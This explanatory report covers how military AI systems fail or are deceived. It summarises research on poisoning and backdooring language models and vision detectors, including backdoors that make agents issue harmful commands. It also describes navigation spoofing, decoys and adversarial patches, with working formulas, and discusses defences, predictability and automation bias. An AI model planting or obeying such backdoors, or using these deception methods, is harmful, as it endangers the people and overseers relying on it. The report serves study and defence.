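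Availability poisoning is easier to catch. Vassilev and colleagues observe that it usually shows up in standard measures of performance, but this assumes that the test data are clean. If an intruder relabels ambulances as targets before the army divides its archive into training and test images, both sets will be corrupted. When the model then classifies an ambulance as a target, the test will count that as correct. A test set that different people collect, label and store separately would avoid this.

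### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Most of the recent measurements come from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

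Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that large models are easier to poison, since a bigger collection gives an attacker more places to insert the same few documents. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a finished product, and in a related experiment further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor.

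Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then put each through several further stages of clean training. The backdoor was meant to make the finished model issue a harmful computer command. With a trigger that occurs naturally in the target's own files, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With an artificial trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. On standard tests of ability before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning.

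The 0.1% share came to roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the artificial trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Their results therefore show that a backdoor can last, but not that 250 documents are enough to plant a lasting one.

*SilentCall* (2026) gives another reason not to treat 250 as a general threshold. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples. As Souly and colleagues had found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher.

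The closest evidence for military computer vision comes from TNO, a Dutch research organization. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used them to train two versions of a widely used detector. They added a coloured patch to some of the training images and changed the labels to "military truck", to test whether the patch would later make the detector mistake other vehicles for military trucks.

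The attack worked poorly. With 20% of the images poisoned, a level tested only on the newer detector, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 30% poisoned, the best result was 39.4%. With 40%, it reached 52.2% on the older detector, but that detector's score on clean images, which combines false and missed identifications, fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop any competent tester would notice. The detectors also mislabelled many images without a patch as military trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than that for patched images. They may simply have learned from the many wrong labels, in which case even the modest success rates overstate how well the backdoor worked.

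The high percentages are not very reassuring for an army. In a collection this small, 30% is at most 437 images, and an attacker could feasibly insert that many into a much larger public dataset. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, as it does in language models, a large military dataset could be easier to poison than the TNO experiment suggests. But the number alone cannot explain how well the attack works on images. With 30% of the data poisoned, the original version of the attack succeeded 75.7% of the time on a civilian collection of 9,963 images, but only 48.5% of the time on one with hundreds of thousands.

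The language-model figures do not apply directly to a drone's camera. A language model receives a trigger phrase exactly as typed, while a painted mark looks different to a camera as distance, angle and light change. Liezenga and colleagues added their patches digitally, so they did not test the effect of these changes either. The experiments show that backdoors in large models can be easy to plant and hard to remove, and that one method did poorly on one small set of military images. They do not establish a number of poisoned images below which an army is safe.

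### Stolen training data

Kostopoulos also warns of espionage, in which an enemy copies the training data and labels. This makes other attacks easier, though it is not poisoning because it does not change the model. According to the primer, the enemy can anticipate how a weapon will react to a given input and choose which part of the data chain to attack.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a mechanism that makes this plausible. An attacker who cannot reach the real model can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original. Such attacks often transfer because different models trained on similar tasks tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. The method works for both evasion and poisoning. An attacker can often target a commercial service without stolen data by querying the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent evasion methods. An enemy can rarely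 query a military targeting model, so a stolen dataset is probably more useful to an attacker in war than in business. The same is probably true of a captured drone, since it may carry the model itself.

Keeping training data secret therefore helps somewhat against evasion, but knowing the data's origin does not. Liezenga and colleagues report that military developers increasingly rely on open datasets and ready-made models because building everything from scratch is very slow and sometimes impossible. This limits how much secrecy can help, since an enemy can download the same datasets and models.

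### Defences

Provenance records show where each item of data came from, who labelled it and how it has changed since. To make these records hard to falsify, the supplier can compute a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and sign the list of hashes with a secret key. The army can then check the signature and the files before training. Vassilev and colleagues recommend such checks for large datasets from the web, where a published list may contain only the pictures' addresses, and a new owner of a site can replace the pictures.

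A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the label was right. If a dishonest contractor labels an ambulance as a target and then signs the file, it will pass the check. An honest soldier's photograph of a dummy truck will also pass. Provenance is still the most useful defence against the intruder in the primer's example, who alters stored labels. After an attack, if investigators trace a fault to one supplier, good records let them remove all of that supplier's data and retrain the system.

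The records also have to cover the origins of any public model an army adapts. The army may carefully guard the images it uses to adapt the model, but somebody else may already have poisoned the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived this kind of adaptation, and Hu and colleagues' result also suggests that they can.

Data filtering means removing suspicious items from the training set before training. Liezenga and colleagues built a filter around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds ordinary scenery well but unusual patches badly, so a large error in one part of the image suggests tampering. They trained it on everyday civilian photographs, which helps an army that has no military dataset it knows to be clean. Given one poisoned and one clean image from the military collection, the filter would rate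 the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time.

That is a good result for visible patches, but the filter checks images, not labels, so it would pass a genuine photograph of an ambulance labelled as a target. Half of the images in the test were poisoned, and in practice the share would be far lower. If 250 of 100,000 images were poisoned, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would leave staff about 5,200 images to review. Of those, 225 would be poisoned, and another 25 poisoned images would remain undetected in the dataset.

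Filters that judge each image separately can also underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The effect appeared in both language models and an image classifier. The researchers attribute it to the ambiguity of the poisoned examples alone, which the clean ones reduce by helping the model learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Adding more clean data can therefore strengthen the backdoor.

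Model inspection looks for a backdoor in the finished model. One approach searches for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same label, which would suggest a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so they may miss a trigger that changes with the image. Another trains a second model to recognise poisoned ones, but this first requires thousands of example models. Even in theory, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. A model that labels every vehicle with a certain emblem hostile may have a backdoor, or may have correctly learned the enemy's emblem.

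Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers can divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and decide each output by a vote among the models. With 51 models, an attacker who inserts ten images can corrupt at most ten models, and the other 41 will outvote those if they agree. But each model learns from much less data. The TNO collection would provide fewer than 30 images per model, so this defence suits large datasets better than the small ones that armies often have.

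Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check a system's actions before it carries them out. For the drone, this could mean that a second sensor or an analyst must confirm a label before it leads to a strike. The check only helps if it doesn't depend on the same poisoned data.

### Evidence from war

There is no publicly documented case of an enemy poisoning the training data of a military AI system. In the 2026 conference paper *AI Warfare*, Wang, Makanju and Shao call dataset poisoning a powerful weapon, but their example is research on US military scenarios, not an actual attack.

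The real cases Vassilev and colleagues list are all civilian. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted the chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft, which had made it, withdrew it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from material that strangers sent them. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

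The lack of publicly known military cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. An army that discovered a poisoned model would have good reason to keep it secret, and an untriggered backdoor gives no sign that it exists. Even after a backdoor is triggered, investigators could easily mistake the result for an ordinary data fault. There is also no public evidence for estimating how common such attacks are, so claims that poisoning is already a major weapon of war go beyond what is known.

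The civilian cases suggest that the risk is greatest when an army retrains a model every few weeks on new footage from the front, because the enemy decides what the drone will see there. A model that the army trains once, on an archive it controls, is hard for an enemy to poison. Signing the footage after the flight would protect it from later tampering, but would not reveal whether the trucks were real.

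## Spoofing, decoys and jamming

An enemy without access to the training data can still deceive a working system through its sensors. UNIDIR usually calls this spoofing, but the word's meaning has changed between publications, and the term covers several techniques that need different defences.

### How UNIDIR's use of the word changed

In the 2019 primer, Kostopoulos puts spoofing under "denial of data", next to jamming. He describes spoofing as filling the sensors with meaningless "noise" that confuses the algorithm and disrupts the opponent's decisions. But he classifies misleading a sensor with an altered radio wave as data poisoning, along with putting stickers on a stop sign. A counterfeit navigation signal could therefore go under either heading.

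By 2021, "spoofing" had come to mean feeding a system false data that it accepts as real. Popular Science, reporting on *Known Unknowns* the day it came out, used the word for an enemy's attempt to fool a robot with false or misleading data. In one scenario in the article, an autonomous scout gets its location from a nearby mobile-phone tower, an adversary feeds it wrong information, and the scout marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. *Electronic / Electromagnetic Counterspace Capabilities*, an entry in UNIDIR's lexicon of space security, distinguishes spoofing from jamming most clearly. Jammers generate noise on the frequency a system uses, while spoofing gets the system to accept a fake signal, which can carry false data or false commands.

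The later meaning is more useful because noise usually gives some warning, while a believable false signal gives none. When noise floods a drone's receiver, the operator is likely to see positions that jump about or vanish. If the drone accepts a false position, it reports that position just as it would a true one.

Still, the primer's "noise" describes a real tactic. Kunertova (2026) warns in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that adversaries can flood decision-support software with inputs that are inaccurate or fit no category. A hundred cheap dummy trucks would have a similar effect on the analysts who check a drone's reports. The system would identify each dummy as a real truck, and the analysts would be unable to pick out the real ones.

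### What the sensor receives

For the reconnaissance drone, the techniques work as follows:

| Technique | What the sensor receives | What the system infers | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise that drowns out the real signal | Nothing, or that the signal is lost | Hover, land, turn back or continue on its other sensors |
| False navigation signal | A well-formed imitation of a satellite signal | It is somewhere else | Fly off course, or report a real truck in the wrong place |
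| Physical decoy | A true image or echo of a fake object | A truck is there | Report or attack the fake |
| Adversarial example | An image of a real object with a crafted pattern on it | The wrong label, or no object at all | Ignore a truck, or report a civilian vehicle as one |

Jamming removes data, so it belongs with incomplete data in the 2021 list of data issues. Spoofing and decoys supply false data. A designer can prepare for jamming by deciding what a drone should do when it loses a signal, but the drone won't follow that plan if it doesn't notice anything wrong.

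Forging a position takes some arithmetic. A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and multiplies the time by the speed of light, c. For a satellite at a known position s_i, the measured distance is

ρ_i = |x − s_i| + cb,

where x is the receiver's position and b is the error of its clock. The position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. A spoofer transmits imitations with arrival times that fit a false x. An error of one microsecond in a measured time adds 300 metres to the distance.

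With five or more satellites, the receiver can check whether all the equations agree. This exposes one faulty signal, but not a spoofer who changes every signal consistently, because the false position then solves all the equations. If a drone on its route receives a false position 300 metres to the east, its flight controller steers it west until the error seems to be gone, and the drone ends up 300 metres west of its route.

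The signals a sensor receives from a decoy are genuine. A wooden truck reflects light into the camera, and a model that has learned what trucks look like correctly gives it a high score. Decoys for radar can be very small. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research organization RAND, notes that a metal corner reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can appear on radar as an object of 500 square metres.

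An adversarial example exploits the model itself. In the simplest method, which Zhang and colleagues also used, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where x is now the image, y its correct label, and L the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The attacker moves every pixel a small step ε in the harmful direction. A person may not notice any single step, but thousands of them together can change the label. An enemy in the field cannot edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, so he has to print or paint a pattern, called a patch, that still works as the distance, angle and light change.

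### Three civilian experiments

Policy texts on spoofing repeatedly cite a few experiments with civilian systems. These experiments, from 2018 to 2021, are now outdated because the models they fooled are several generations old.

The stop-sign attack comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018). The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign. The attack worked on every image taken from fixed positions in the laboratory and on 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. But the researchers had full knowledge of the classifier and gave it only pictures they had already cropped to the sign. They did not test the attack on a self-driving car, so the results don't show whether one would have failed to stop.

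Retellings of the experiment left out those limits. In Breaking Defense's *Big bad data achilles heel of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brian Sadler, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, described tape that makes a stop sign look like a yield sign. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a few pieces of tape causing a self-driving car to mistake the sign for a green light. The 2018 experiment showed neither result, although both illustrate the same weakness.

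In the second experiment, in 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to accelerate. The car was using a cruise control that takes its speed from road signs, not the self-driving mode that Popular Science describes, and the driver braked before it reached 85. A newer version of the camera did not misread the sign. The experiment is still the most instructive of the three for a military reader, because it followed the error from a misread sign to a physical action.

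In 2021, OpenAI's researchers showed a photograph of a Granny Smith apple to CLIP, a model that had learned to match pictures with captions. The correct label scored 85.6%. When they stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on the apple, "iPod" scored 99.7%. CLIP had learned to recognise written words, and the word affected the result more than the fruit did. Popular Science described a wartime version in which a robot clearing explosives ignores a bomb labelled "soccer ball". Whether this could happen depends on the robot's model, because a detector trained only to draw boxes around vehicles does not have this weakness. The risk has grown because designers now build models that handle both images and language into autonomous vehicles. These models may also follow instructions hidden in text, which is a separate problem.

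### Physical attacks at military distances

Zhang and colleagues tested how far such results apply to aerial surveillance. They first tried digital attacks on a classifier that labelled 73% of a standard set of small images correctly. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute model, was less effective but still cut accuracy to 18%.

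They then drove a Jeep through desert and woodland while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). Printed patches lay on the Jeep and beside its route. The researchers had designed the patches with full knowledge of three detection models, and in digital tests they had cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches disrupted detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work against a surveillance aircraft at a realistic distance.

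They add that, at 30 frames a second, even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let a moving vehicle be identified about once every 3.3 seconds, which would be often enough for software to follow it. This estimate is too optimistic about tracking if the patch's failures cluster. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the drone could lose the vehicle for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

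Radar gave a similar result in simulation. Reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score to 56%. Bright reflectors also attract attention, which is a drawback when the aim is to hide a vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. This is convincing for high-altitude surveillance but less reassuring for a small attack drone, which has to come very close to its target and so passes through the range in which the patches worked. The study left decoys for later research, although its scenario treats them as an obvious choice for the enemy because each false alarm takes up analysts' time, and enough of them may lead analysts to ignore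 the system.

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) finds that stickers and patches still cause misreadings across different models and conditions. It reviewed 237 papers, of which 115 were mainly about defences and 68 about attacks. It gives most weight to what follows a misreading, because in an autonomous vehicle one model's output feeds straight into planning and control, with little or no human oversight. It also criticises tests on still images for rarely capturing these later effects. Results depend heavily on the model, the distance and what the attacker knows, so there is no general success rate for attacks or defences, and a government that wants a figure for its own drone has to test that drone.

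### Interference in war and in civilian traffic

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns navigation. The Lieber Institute's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026) describes jamming and spoofing as increasingly common ways to disrupt drones and satellite-guided weapons, citing the Russia-Ukraine war and Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel.

Civilian ships and aircraft use the same satellites. Emirates 24/7's *Weapon Without Missiles* reports that more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf suffered navigation failures on 28 February 2026. The count comes from Windward, a firm that sells shipping intelligence, and "failure" can mean either a false position or no position. In aviation, the Swedish Transport Agency counted 733 reports of satellite-navigation interference in 2025 by 28 August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. Such counts usually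 combine jamming with spoofing. They also rise when pilots report more diligently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold increase.

An attacker doesn't need a state's resources. *Trojan spoofing*, a study of threats to critical infrastructure, points out that anyone can find software and step-by-step instructions online.

Russia also regularly sends cheap Gerbera drones into Ukraine as decoys among its armed ones. Some of these small foam aircraft carry a lens that makes them look much bigger on radar, so that Ukrainian crews waste missiles on them. Attempts to fool image recognition are harder to document, but the car tyres that Russian crews have laid on the wings of parked bombers are a good candidate. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aeroplane. Tyres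 are cruder than a patch computed to fool a model, but presumably much easier to obtain.

According to UNIDIR's March 2026 briefing, *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems*, interference can cause loss of control and misidentification, but it also drives innovation. A drone that depends on an operator's radio link is useless once the enemy jams the link. An army can instead connect the drone by fibre-optic cable or let it identify and attack targets by itself. UNIDIR describes autonomous weapons as partly a response to jamming. Autonomy avoids the jamming, which the army would have noticed at once, but makes the drone rely more on a camera and a model that an enemy can deceive without anyone noticing.

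UNIDIR gave the subject much more attention in the autumn of 2026. It published an explainer, *Electromagnetic disruption, peace and security* (2026), in September and a study of drones, *Electronic Warfare and Innovations in Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2026), in October. It then held a conference in Geneva on 11 November, *Innovations Dialogue 2026* (2026), on the premise that the electromagnetic spectrum "remains underexplored in arms control and disarmament discussions". Its five panels covered topics from battlefield connectivity and the effects on civilians to what disarmament diplomats could do.

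The most promising part of the programme was the last panel, which brought together a UN disarmament official and officials from the UN agencies for telecommunications, civil aviation and shipping. Those agencies treat interference as a safety matter, and pilots and captains can report incidents that an army would keep secret. But the programme covered only part of the problem. No panel title mentioned AI, and a conference about the spectrum has little reason to discuss wooden trucks or painted patterns.

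### Defences and what they cost

The most general defence is to compare readings from sensors that an enemy would have to fool in different ways. A wooden truck may deceive a camera but look cold to a thermal imager. Kunertova describes drones that guard against false navigation signals by matching live pictures of the ground with stored satellite images and combining the result with data from inertial sensors, which track the drone's own movements.

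These checks have limits. Inertial estimates drift, so the drone has to tolerate some disagreement, and a spoofer can stay within that tolerance by moving the false position slowly. At half a metre a second, the error reaches 300 metres in ten minutes. Matching pictures of the ground works badly over snow or water. The enemy can also improve its decoys by putting a heater under the bonnet, though this makes each one more expensive.

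Designers also have to decide what happens when two sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. If the drone reports a truck only when both sensors detect one, a decoy fools it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, but it misses a real truck 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time. If one detection is enough, a decoy fools it 36% of the time and it misses a real truck 4% of the time. For reconnaissance, an army might accept more false reports in order to miss fewer trucks. For a strike, requiring agreement is safer for civilians, but it also lets the enemy protect a truck by fooling only one sensor.

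Authenticated signals help receivers detect forged navigation data. The European Galileo system has offered them to all users since July 2025. Each satellite attaches a short code to its message, computed with a secret key, and publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver then checks that the code fits the message. A forger cannot compute the code in time because the key isn't yet public. But the code protects only the content of the message, not its time of arrival, so an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a slight delay may still succeed. Armed forces can use fully encrypted signals, but they must distribute the keys and protect them in drones that will sometimes crash behind enemy lines. Both authenticated and encrypted signals can still be jammed.

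Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call the defences against attacks on satellite navigation relatively mature. The Gulf figures are consistent with this, because many ships don't carry the best available equipment. Many cheap drones will probably lack it too. Kunertova observes that the trend towards cheaper weapons makes shielding and hardening difficult, since they add cost and weight and reduce endurance. An army that expects to lose a drone within days will hesitate to double its price to protect it.

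Making the vision model itself resistant is also expensive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, points to high training costs and a higher error rate on ordinary inputs. In one sample it cites, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the work. Raff and colleagues argue that other design choices can often avoid the risk. Zhang and colleagues found that some defences reduce accuracy under attack. They considered dividing the training data among three models and keeping two in reserve in case the enemy stole the first, but each model then learned from less data and was only 10–12% accurate under attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything. They prefer to run several models that examine the picture at different scales, since a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at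 all of them.

### Old deception or a new problem?

Kostopoulos writes that military deception is as old as war, and Kunertova argues that AI makes the consequences of vulnerabilities more serious but doesn't create new kinds of vulnerability. Most of the field evidence supports them. False navigation signals exploit the receiver, and they would also mislead a human pilot who trusted the display. Radar decoys waste missiles whether a person or a program chooses the target. Zhang and colleagues argue that transmitters that insert false objects into radar images can fool people as well as software, so an enemy has no reason to use a trick that fools only the software. They compare the present with the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's radar and the advantage went to whoever noticed and responded faster.

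The Belfer Center takes the opposite view, arguing that ordinary cyberattacks exploit coding mistakes that programmers can correct, while attacks on AI exploit limits of the algorithms that nobody can currently fix. This argument is strong for adversarial examples but weak for everything else that UNIDIR calls spoofing. A camouflaged truck is hard for both people and machines to see, but a person would have easily recognized the stickered stop sign. When a pattern affects only the machine, a human supervisor may see nothing suspicious, or may never look at the image.

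Autonomy also changes how errors combine. If ten gunners each have an independent 30% chance of mistaking a decoy for a tank, the chance that all ten do so is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Ten drones that use the same model and approach from similar angles do not err independently, so the chance that all of them attack the decoy could be close to 30%. If a school bus happened to carry a pattern that the model mistakes for a tank, the same error could lead all ten drones to strike it.

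The shared model makes repair quicker as well. Zhang and colleagues estimate that engineers need days or weeks to develop a software update, which can then reach a fleet within hours, whereas retraining personnel takes weeks. But somebody first has to notice the deception, which Zhang and colleagues admit depends partly on luck. Kunertova writes that as military AI systems grow more complex, the forces that use them may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure.

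The argument that the problem is new is strongest where a weapon fires without anyone checking the evidence. UNIDIR's lexicon describes electronic attacks on space systems as generally reversible, because the system usually recovers when the false signal stops, but a strike made on a false signal cannot be undone.

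## Predictability, understandability and trust

Before sending out an autonomous weapon, a commander has to judge what it will probably do. Bad data and deception make this harder, because the weapon may not behave as it did in testing. Holland Michel examined this problem in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which UNIDIR published in September 2020 while the GGE was in session. Delegates widely agreed that such weapons should be predictable and understandable. But *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, acknowledged that delegates were unclear about what the two words meant and how to measure or enforce an acceptable level of either.

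The basic idea in UNIDIR (2021) is that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Holland Michel argues that neither predictability nor understandability depends on the machine alone. A weapon's predictability also depends on where and against whom an army uses it, and its understandability depends on who is trying to understand it. An army therefore has to decide how much of each is enough for each particular use, and can't settle this once when the weapon is built.

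### Three kinds of predictability

Technical predictability is the degree to which a system's performance on a task in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. A reconnaissance drone that finds 95% of trucks both in trials and at the front is technically predictable, and so is a less effective one that finds 60% in both places.

Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's individual actions on a mission. A drone searching a valley for trucks changes its route according to what its camera picks up, so its operator cannot know beforehand which farm track it will follow, even if the drone never makes a mistake. Holland Michel considers some operational unpredictability inherent in every autonomous system.

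The predictability of effects concerns what finally happens to people and property, and it depends on the other two. Suppose an armed drone has orders to destroy an army truck somewhere along a road. There is a 30% chance that the truck is in a village, where the explosion would harm civilians. The drone picks the right vehicle 95% of the time and otherwise hits a civilian one. The chance that its attack harms civilians is

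0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1 = 33.5%.

A perfect model would lower this only to 30%, because the commander still would not know where the drone would strike. Forbidding attacks in the village would lower it to 5% with the existing model. In this example, limiting where the drone can act helps much more than improving its accuracy could.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes a simpler distinction in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*. Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing how a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense it means knowing the outcome. The broad sense matches Holland Michel's predictability of effects, while the narrow sense is closer to understandability. Two delegates who both call for "predictable" weapons may therefore want quite different things.

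### Reliability

Reliability is how often a system fails, while predictability, as the ICRC puts it, concerns how the system will perform in a particular circumstance. Suppose two drones each fail on 1% of flights, but one fails whenever there is fog and never otherwise, while the other fails at random. They are equally reliable, but a commander who checks the weather forecast can avoid nearly all of the first drone's failures by keeping it on the ground in fog, whereas a forecast doesn't help with the second. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) makes the same distinction because a failure can itself be predictable.

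The first drone also has disadvantages. On a coast with fog on 30% of flights, it would fail 30% of the time, while the second drone would still fail 1% of the time. Sending two drones of the first type doesn't help in fog, because both fail, whereas two of the second type would both fail on only 0.01% of missions if their failures are independent. A failure that the owner can predict may also be useful to an enemy, who can move its trucks on a foggy day if it finds out about the weakness.

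The example also shows that the definition of technical predictability is ambiguous, because whether a system meets it depends partly on how finely testers divide up the conditions. The second drone fails at the same rate in testing and in use, so it counts as technically predictable even though nobody can tell which flight will go wrong. The first drone's overall failure rate rises from 1% to 30% on the coast, so it seems unpredictable by that measure. But it behaves in fog and in clear air exactly as it did in the tests, so it counts as predictable if each condition is assessed separately.

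### What raises or lowers predictability

Holland Michel's study names several factors that affect predictability. The examples here are illustrations:

| Factor | More predictable | Less predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detecting an incoming shell | Finding hostile vehicles in traffic |
| Environment | Open sea | A city under bombardment |
| Self-learning | A model fixed after testing | A model that changes in the field |
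| Duration | Seconds | Many hours |
| Interacting systems | One drone | A swarm, or two opposing swarms |
| Adversary | None, or one who knows little about the system | One who studies the system and adapts |

Older air-defence guns such as the Phalanx, which fire automatically at incoming missiles, do well on most of these. The Dutch peace organization PAX points out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that such weapons stay in a fixed position, which limits the area in which they operate. They have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons.

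Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive into, are less predictable. The report *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* finds that as their range and flight time have grown, it has become harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. This is partly because the area a munition can reach grows with the square of its flying time. A munition that flies at 100 km an hour can reach any point within 10 km in six minutes, an area of about 314 square km. In half an hour it can reach any point within 50 km, an area of about 7,850 square km, with more kinds of terrain and more people in it.

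The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of machines. Two drones form one pair, but 50 form 1,225. Spazian and colleagues warn that systems which act on one another, for example within a swarm, can create feedback loops that cause unintended effects.

Self-learning is a problem for testers because the system changes after they approve it, so the one in use is no longer quite the one they tested. It is also a problem for operators because, as Puscas (2022) explains in the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the system learns differently in training and in the field, and instructors cannot show them exactly how it will change.

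### Understandability depends on the person

Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp why a system acts as it does. The engineer who trained a drone's model may know that it confuses hay wagons with trucks at dusk, while a soldier who has used the drone for a week probably doesn't. Understandability also depends on workload. An experienced operator who easily follows one drone on a quiet morning may lose track of four during an attack.

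The interface affects what information the operator has. Puscas uses a standard three-level model of situation awareness, in which an operator perceives what is there, then comprehends what it means, then projects what will happen next. A box marked "truck" on the screen supports perception, but it doesn't help the operator work out that the truck is heading for a bridge, or that the drone will follow it over a village.

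US policy requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas warns against interpreting this as a requirement for simple screens, since many specialists think a simple display merely hides a system's complexity from its user. But an operator under fire has little time to read a screen that shows everything.

An operator who trusts the drone because they have watched it succeed 200 times is less likely to ask why it chose a certain vehicle, and so may never learn that the reason was bad.

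### How data failures affect predictability

Distribution shift lowers technical predictability because the system was tested under conditions that no longer apply. Holland Michel therefore concluded in *Known Unknowns* that an autonomous system cannot always be expected to perform in the field exactly as it did in testing.

An adversary can also make a model fail more often than its tests suggest. Suppose a drone's model misreads one image in 100 during testing. If nobody is trying to fool it and conditions stay the same, about 1% of the images it meets will be ones it misreads. But an enemy who has discovered some of those images can show the drone only those. The tested error rate then no longer applies, because it was an average over images the testers chose. A backdoor makes the problem worse because the enemy who planted it can predict the drone's behaviour better than its owner can.

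Deception also makes autonomous systems harder to understand. Jamming usually alerts the operator, but a good decoy or a false position gives the operator no reason to question the drone's behaviour. Popular Science observes that people who have not heard about a machine's errors will probably assume it is accurate. In the field, it is also hard to work out how the machine reached its decision.

### Calibrated trust

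Puscas describes calibrated trust as trust that matches what an automated system can do. When the system's performance varies with conditions, an operator's trust needs to vary too. An operator who relies on an overall test score in all conditions may trust the model slightly too little in clear air and far too much in smoke. *AI and International Security*, a later UNIDIR study by Puscas (2023), links both over-reliance and under-reliance to misunderstanding a system's limits.

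Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good reasons to doubt it. High reliability can make it worse. Puscas calls this the "automation conundrum": the more robust the automation, the less ready its supervisors are to notice a failure and take over. If the drone raises 20 alerts a day and one in ten is false, the operator deals with two errors every day and stays in practice. With one false alert in 1,000, the operator sees an error about once in 50 days and may have stopped checking by then. Spazian and colleagues note that backup systems meant to reduce risk can also undermine human oversight.

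This literature repeatedly cites two accidents from 2003, when US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in Iraq. The displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. Puscas cites an army psychologist who concluded from experience with such systems that an automated weapon operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

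The other accident is good evidence about stress and displays but weak evidence for automation bias. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with the computerized Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Puscas blames a badly designed display and too much trust in Aegis. But US military investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending, so more trust in Aegis's reading might have saved the aircraft.

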